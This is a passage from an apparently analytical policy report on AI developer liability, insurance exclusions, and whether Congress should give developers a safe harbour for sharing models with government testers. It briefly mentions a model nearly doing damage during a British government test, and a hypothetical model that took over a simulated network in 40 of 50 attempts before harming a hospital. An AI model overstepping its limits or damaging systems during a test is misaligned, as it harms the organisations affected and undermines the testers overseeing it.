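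Other proposals in Congress would override state law, which could protect developers even without an explicit safe harbour. The House draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators working on a federal duty of care have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. A developer might well use a government test as part of that proof. Whether the test would also help against a hospital's lawsuit depends on whether the final bill overrode state negligence law.

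By autumn, momentum in Congress favored more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described a push by senators of both parties to make the users of advanced models liable as well as their makers. A week later, Representative Trahan presented her draft to make suits easier, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan to address catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With the Treasury secretary also opposed to a liability shield, a broad one looks unlikely to pass soon.

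### What developers can insure

Developers can buy some liability insurance without waiting for Congress to act, but probably not enough to cover a disaster. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to people cited in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims over pirated books.

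Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of that settlement. In the filing for its planned IPO, the company warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities, so it may have to cover some of other parties' losses as well as its own.

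Insurers are becoming more cautious about covering ordinary businesses too. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found in July that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks from policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered. This could increase the pressure on developers, because if a company's AI agent wrecks a supplier's network and the company's policy excludes AI, the supplier has more reason to seek compensation from the developer.

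Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed four government measures to build a stronger AI insurance market. Insurers have little experience on which to base prices for AI risks, and test results could help. A developer could show an insurer a good report in the hope of a lower premium. But the developer would need permission to disclose a classified result, and the insurer would also want to know about any bad reports.

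### The argument for a safe harbour

The argument for protecting developers that share their models assumes that sharing reduces risk, that liability deters sharing, and that protection would increase sharing enough to outweigh the reduction in developers' care.

There is good evidence that sharing models with government testers can reduce risk. Testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's safeguards that the companies had missed and then fixed. But sharing also creates some risk, because agencies can leak a model's secrets and a model can do damage during a test, as Mythos 5 nearly did in Britain. Sharing helps only if the testers have time to find something and the developer acts on it. Under a badly written safe harbor, a developer could qualify for protection by handing over its model two days before release to a center too busy to look at it.

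The second premise is plausible, since a report of a danger can later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about it. Fear of lawsuits has stopped companies in other industries from cooperating with the government. In 1976, vaccine makers' insurers refused to cover a national swine flu programme, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without liability protection. Congress made the United States the defendant in their place, and the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people.

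Five AI developers have signed testing agreements with no public evidence that they received liability protection, and at least two have renewed theirs. The terms are secret, so some agreements may include an indemnity or a promise about how the government will use findings, but no agreement with an agency could take away an outsider's right to sue. Although these companies signed, liability may still affect how much they share, such as whether they give testers internal incident logs or only a working copy of the model. It may also matter more to developers that have not signed.

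Immunity would also weaken the incentive that liability gives developers to look for dangers before release. Developers would instead have to submit the model for testing, which is easier than making it safe.

The third premise depends on numbers that nobody has. A simple model at least shows which ones matter. Let *H* be the harm expected each year if developers shared no models, *s* the proportion of models they share, and *r* the proportion of harm that testing prevents for a shared model. If the risk is spread evenly across models, the expected harm is

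H × (1 − s × r)

Suppose testing prevents 30% of the harm from a shared model, and let *H* be the expected harm without testing. If liability protection raises sharing from 60% to 90%, expected harm falls from 0.82*H* to 0.73*H*, provided developers are as careful as before. If they become less careful, *H* rises, and a rise of more than about 12% would outweigh the benefit.

| Models shared before protection | Models shared with protection | Rise in underlying harm that cancels the benefit |
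|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 80% | 95% | 6% |
| 95% | 100% | 2% |

If the leading developers already share nearly all their important models, broad liability protection can achieve very little, and it would be harmful if it made them even slightly less careful. The case for protection is stronger if it gets testers much deeper access, because that would raise *r* for every model, including those that developers already share.

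Evidence from other fields suggests that protection can increase reporting, but the effect varies. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the sharing of cyber threat information since the 2015 law's long-term authorization ended, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants. This is weak evidence about the effect of protection, because temporary extensions kept the law's protections in place for most of that time.

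Aviation offers a more encouraging example. Since the 1970s, pilots who report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA within 10 days have generally been able to avoid an FAA penalty if they meet some other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The protection gives pilots a reason to report but still allows injured passengers to sue them.

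### A broad safe harbour or a narrow one

A broad safe harbour would protect a developer from claims over harm its model caused after release, if the developer had submitted the model for testing. A narrow one would protect only the act of sharing, as the 2015 cybersecurity law does.

| Claim | Broad safe harbour | Narrow safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital sues because a criminal used the released model to attack it | Barred | Allowed |
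| A customer sues because the developer gave testers records of the customer's misuse | Barred | Barred |
| A plaintiff alleges that developers broke antitrust law by comparing weaknesses | Barred, if the law covers antitrust | Barred, if the law covers antitrust |
| A company sues over damage the model did during the test | Probably barred | Depends on the wording |

The evidence better supports the narrow version. Developers already share models while fully liable for what happens after release, so they do not seem to need immunity from the hospital's claim. They may need to know that sharing a customer's records or a list of weaknesses will not lead to a separate lawsuit. A narrow law would also take much less away from victims, which should make it easier to pass.

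A developer's biggest worry is that a tester's warning will become evidence against it, and liability protection in return for sharing models would not solve that. Congress could do so directly by keeping test reports out of civil trials. It already does something similar for air crashes. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, though they can use its investigators' factual findings.

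In the earlier example of a nine-day hospital shutdown, such a rule might keep the testers' conclusions from the jury but let the hospital show that the model had taken over a simulated network in 40 of 50 attempts. A stricter rule would exclude that figure too, so the hospital would have to use the developer's own records to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Congress could also withdraw the protection if a developer released a model without fixing the problems the testers had found. The report could then still be used against a company that had ignored it. The hospital's developer added a filter but never asked the testers to try it, so the two sides would probably argue over whether an untested filter counts as a fix.
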